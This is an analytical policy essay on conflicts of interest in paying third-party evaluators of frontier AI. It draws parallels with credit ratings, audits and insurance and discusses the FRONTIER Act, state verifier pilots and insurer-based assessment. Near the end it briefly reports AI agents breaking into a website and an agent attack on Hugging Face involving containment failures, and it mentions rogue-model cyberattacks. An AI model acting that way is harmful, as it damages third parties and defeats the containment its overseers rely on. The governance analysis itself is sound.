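A developer that assesses its own model is more like a company issuing earnings guidance than a sell-side analyst forecasting another company's profits, since it knows more than any outsider and can influence the outcome. Self-interest doesn't always make guidance optimistic, because managers often talk forecasts down so that the company can beat them. A developer might similarly understate a model's abilities if a high estimate would oblige it to add costly safeguards.

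*Independent Evaluations* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, gives some reasons to value self-assessment. Developers have access to the relevant material and more mature methods than outsiders. Pressure to publish can also make an internal review less rigorous. But NTIA considers self-assessment unlikely to be sufficient, partly because companies may judge themselves more leniently.

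The most useful test in finance, comparing affiliated with unaffiliated forecasters, is hard to repeat in AI. All analysts can read a listed company's accounts, but most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and publicly accessible products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). If a developer reports that a safeguard blocks 99% of attacks and an outsider finds that it blocks 90%, the developer may have exaggerated, or the outsider may have tested a different version.

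### Which pressures carry over

Studies of analysts linked optimism to promotions and trading revenue. There seem to be no comparable data on AI evaluators, but similar motives exist. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) notes that evaluators may depend on repeat contracts from one developer, own shares in a former employer, or later take jobs at companies they have assessed. The hope of a job may bias evaluators even without a fee, since analysts covering banks made forecasts that were slightly easier to beat for banks that could hire them.

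Unfavourable results can also go unpublished. Developers who give outsiders confidential access can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment, according to Brundage and colleagues. Readers could respond by assuming the worst about anything a developer doesn't disclose. AI Lab Watch, a project that scores developers on safety, did something similar, according to Buck of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. It initially rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little, and some Google DeepMind employees said this made the ratings less credible. But if evaluators use their best guess, a developer whose security is worse than they expect gets a better rating by staying silent.

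AI developers have more control over the standards they are judged by than bond issuers had. A bank designing a CDO had to satisfy a rating agency's model, even if the agency sometimes relaxed it. AI developers write their own safety frameworks, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous. An auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its framework would approve a developer that had loosened the framework first.

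Evaluators' dependence on a few clients is another close parallel. Reputation gave weaker protection against biased ratings for mortgage securities than for corporate bonds, because a few arrangers supplied most of the mortgage deals. Similarly, only a handful of companies train the most advanced AI models. An AI evaluator with ten equally large clients and no other income would get 10% of its revenue from each, which is enough to break the SEC's rule for rating agencies.

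As with credit ratings, some users of AI assessments want accuracy, while others mainly want a passing result. A hospital choosing a diagnostic system needs to know whether it works. But a company that needs a certificate to win a contract or defend against a lawsuit may benefit from a lenient assessment, as life insurers did from generous private letter ratings.

### How soon anyone finds out

Analysts were most biased where their opinions were hardest to check. If AI developers are similar, their claims about catastrophic risks are probably more biased than their claims about capabilities, which are easier to check. For example, an outsider with access to the same model can retest a coding score within days. The best-documented disagreements are about capability scores, but this may be because outsiders can check them.

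Developers get much less feedback on their estimates of catastrophic risk. Suppose ten developers each put the yearly chance that their models cause a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, but the true chance for each is 1 in 100. If the risks are independent, there is about a 60% chance of no catastrophe in five years, compared with 95% if the developers are right. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower estimate.

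This also weakens the usual defence of paid evaluators, which is that they will protect their reputations. Critics reply that markets often can't see when auditors and rating agencies have failed, as *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) notes. Smaller incidents, such as an agent breaking into a website, give more frequent evidence about AI, but only if developers detect and report them.

### The case for letting developers pay

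Developers can give hired evaluators confidential access and let them start work before a model's release. Supporters of private verification say it draws on more expertise than governments have. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, adds that private verification can adapt as models change, because legislators don't have to write detailed technical standards into law.

In one study, issuer-paid ratings predicted default better than investor-paid ones. A developer-paid evaluator might similarly rank models more accurately than one paid by others, while being slightly too generous to all of them.

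Access can also make an evaluator less independent, because the developer may not invite it back if it publishes harsh findings. Buck says that Redwood largely avoids this problem because it doesn't depend much on official relationships with developers. An evaluator whose whole business is confidential assessments depends entirely on those relationships.

Supporters often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which tests the safety of electrical and other products. Fire insurers backed its creation in 1894 because they had to pay when buildings burned down. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, yet people still trust UL's mark. Weil (2026), a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that this works because the people a product might hurt are usually its buyers, so they want serious tests. Much of the risk from advanced AI falls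 on people who are neither developers nor customers, such as the victims of a cyberattack by a rogue model. Weil therefore expects customers to put too little pressure on AI developers.

Financial audit is another precedent, since companies pay their own auditors. In one famous failure, Arthur Andersen overlooked signs of fraud while auditing the energy company Enron, which was also paying it millions in consulting fees.

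Financial auditors have established accounting rules to apply, but AI evaluators may have no equivalent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the third-party audits and severe-risk evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law relied on methods that do not yet exist. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what they are meant to. Without reliable methods, honest evaluators will often disagree, and in Skreta and Veldkamp's model of credit ratings, disagreement gives issuers more reason to shop for a favourable rating.

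### Independence rules for auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors use confidential information to check developers' safety and security claims, and that they examine the whole company as well as its models. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving to or from a job at a developer. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor. Brundage and colleagues also urge work on other ways to pay auditors and recommend a body to supervise them, modelled on the US overseer of financial auditors. Some contributors work for organisations that assess AI and could gain from more auditing, though many of the proposals would restrict what auditors can do.

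The financial evidence is weakest for disclosure, which did little to make small investors more sceptical of analysts in the 1990s. Standard audit terms could reduce shopping for favourable audits, but an auditor could still loosen its own methods to win the next contract. The evidence is stronger for supervision with real penalties, since analysts' favouritism towards clients faded at the banks in the 2003 settlement but not at other banks.

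Brundage and colleagues also want each audit report to state how much confidence it justifies, on a four-level scale. They recommend level 1, which matches the best current practice, for all advanced developers. Level 2, which relies less on the company's own statements, is their near-term goal for leading developers. Only level 4 would rule out significant deception by the developer, and levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. An auditor can therefore follow every independence rule and still miss something important that the developer has hidden.

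The paper also proposes that audit conclusions lapse once their assumptions no longer hold. This would help with a problem that bond investors faced in 2007, when S&P kept confirming outdated CDO ratings.

### What the law requires now

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess a new model, but it doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach.

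The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Signing is voluntary, but the code specifies when signatories need an independent assessment, as Koivula and Tlaie note. Signatories must use outside evaluators for models that could pose systemic risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

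### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

A bill in the US House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require some AI developers to have a yearly outside audit of whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. The requirement would apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. The developer could pay the auditor, but the fee could not depend on the result, and neither party could have a financial interest in the other.

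Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework and safeguards were adequate. The verifier could catch a developer that had loosened its framework. But the bill treats protection as adequate if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a lenient verifier could justify a pass by assuming large benefits.

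Verifiers would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer then couldn't hide a bad report from the government the way a bond issuer could hide an unwanted rating from investors. The developer could still choose a verifier with a reputation for leniency, or replace a strict one. The government could order extra assessments to check a verifier's findings, much as Griffin and Tang used a rating agency's surveillance reports to check its original assumptions.

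A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. But if nothing went wrong, officials would need considerable expertise to notice that a verifier was too lenient. Weil points out that a government with that expertise would have less need for private verifiers.

The bill would also make verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which victims would have to prove with clear and convincing evidence. More legal liability isn't a simple remedy, however, since the Dodd-Frank Act seems to have made rating agencies stricter but not more accurate. Langenbucher argues that strict liability designed for financial markets is unsuitable for AI evaluators, and prefers accreditation and independence requirements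 like those for the EU's notified bodies, the organisations that certify certain products.

In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (2026), Germer objects that the bill lacks truly independent verification and records made at the time of events. The bill requires developers to report a serious incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Without dated records of what employees knew, a regulator would struggle to show that a developer had waited too long.

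Sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees. *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a page on the legislation tracker LegiScan, showed no further action by September. OpenAI announced support that month for parts of the bill, including the mandatory audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

### State pilots and competition

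Connecticut has already passed a law creating a pilot programme that companies can choose to join. According to Weil, the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court but not fully protect them from liability. The wider AI law takes effect in stages between October 2026 and January 2028, according to Mondaq's *Connecticut Enacts AI Framework While Colorado Scales Back Landmark AI Law*. A similar California bill, SB 813, would have offered stronger legal protection but failed in 2026. Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

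Giving certified companies a legal benefit makes a lenient certificate more valuable, much as capital rules did for generous credit ratings. Companies that doubt they could pass may not apply, so the pilot could have a good record without making the riskiest companies safer.

Fathom, a non-profit that promotes licensed verifiers, favours a competitive market for them. Competition between rating agencies had mixed effects, which may have depended on whom the new agency served. Verifiers competing for developers' fees would resemble Fitch, which competed for issuers. A university or newspaper that could retest the verifiers' findings would be closer to Egan-Jones, which served investors and seems to have made S&P's ratings more informative.

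### Paying assessors from a common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers contribute to a fund that chooses and pays the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which would be about $10 million to $50 million at the spending levels they cite ($19 billion to $100 billion per company). An independent non-profit would run the fund and rotate assessors so that none stayed with one developer for too long.

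Assessors could then no longer win work by pleasing a developer. Senator Franken's plan for structured products followed the same logic, but Congress did not adopt it, so there are no results to study. The closest evidence comes from Europe, where forecasts became more accurate but coverage fell after research was unbundled from trading. Coverage is less likely to fall here, because the fund would be a new source of money.

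The fund would still have to decide which assessors to give more work to. It could hide known flaws in a test model and see who finds them, since it can't wait to see who fails to predict catastrophes. The results would be quick and difficult for assessors to dispute, although skill at finding planted flaws may not carry over to natural ones.

Developers could still have influence even if they didn't choose the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provide the initial funding. If the fund were voluntary, a developer unhappy with the findings could leave it. Developers would also still control what assessors could access, as OpenAI did during METR's investigation of its agents.

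### Making insurers pay for mistakes

Weil would instead require developers to buy liability insurance and let the insurers assess them. Insurers would have to pay the claims if they underestimated the risk and would lose customers if they overestimated it. Car insurers already fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose ratings include how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. Developers would renew their policies each year, and insurers would reassess the risk whenever there was a major change, such as a new training run for an advanced model.

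Insurers have little data on serious harm from AI, but Weil notes that they covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a history of losses. Insurers could charge more to cover models that are hard to assess, which would reward developers for being open.

Research on private letter ratings supports part of the argument. Life insurers had their own money at stake and seem to have priced the risks about correctly, but they still used the generous ratings to hold less capital. An AI insurer might likewise know the true risk but report a lower one to its regulator. Weil would require insurers to disclose their assessments and make them liable for false ones.

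Weil also says the government could oversee insurers through ordinary solvency rules, without judging which models are safe. This seems too optimistic. To know whether an insurer has enough capital, a regulator needs to estimate how much it could lose, and for AI policies that depends on how dangerous the models are. If the regulator relied on the insurer's own estimate, or on an assessor the insurer had hired, the same conflict of interest would return. An insurer could also set its premiums too low and still profit for years before a large claim arrived.

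The most serious problem is harm that the insurer couldn't pay for. In this example, the insurer can pay at most $10 billion:

| Event | Yearly chance | Total harm | Expected harm per year | Expected cost to insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious cyberattack | 2% | $1 billion | $20 million | $20 million |
| Catastrophe | 0.1% | $1 trillion | $1 billion | $10 million |

The insurer would bear the full expected cost of the cyberattack but only 1% of the expected cost of the catastrophe. A precaution that halved the chance of catastrophe would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year but save the insurer only $5 million.

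Weil accepts that premiums would not reflect such extreme risks, and limits the insurance requirement to harms that private capital can cover. For larger harms, he suggests making all leading developers share the cost, as the Price-Anderson Act requires US nuclear operators to do after an accident at any reactor. The government could also pay part of the losses, as it does for terrorism. The US terrorism insurance programme caps total payouts at $100 billion a year, less than 1% of the $16 trillion that Weil cites as the estimated US cost of Covid-19. Congress could set a higher cap for AI, but insurers gain little from preventing losses that taxpayers would cover.

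Weil also proposes that courts award punitive damages after near misses, based on the catastrophe that almost happened. Developers would pay for some dangerous behaviour before it caused a catastrophe, but courts would have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been.

Finally, Weil argues that many precautions against insurable losses, such as stronger containment and closer monitoring of AI agents, would also make catastrophes less likely. This is plausible, and the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face involved containment failures that could matter in a much worse case. But measures that protect against ordinary losses don't always protect against extreme ones, as investors in AAA-rated mortgage CDOs discovered.
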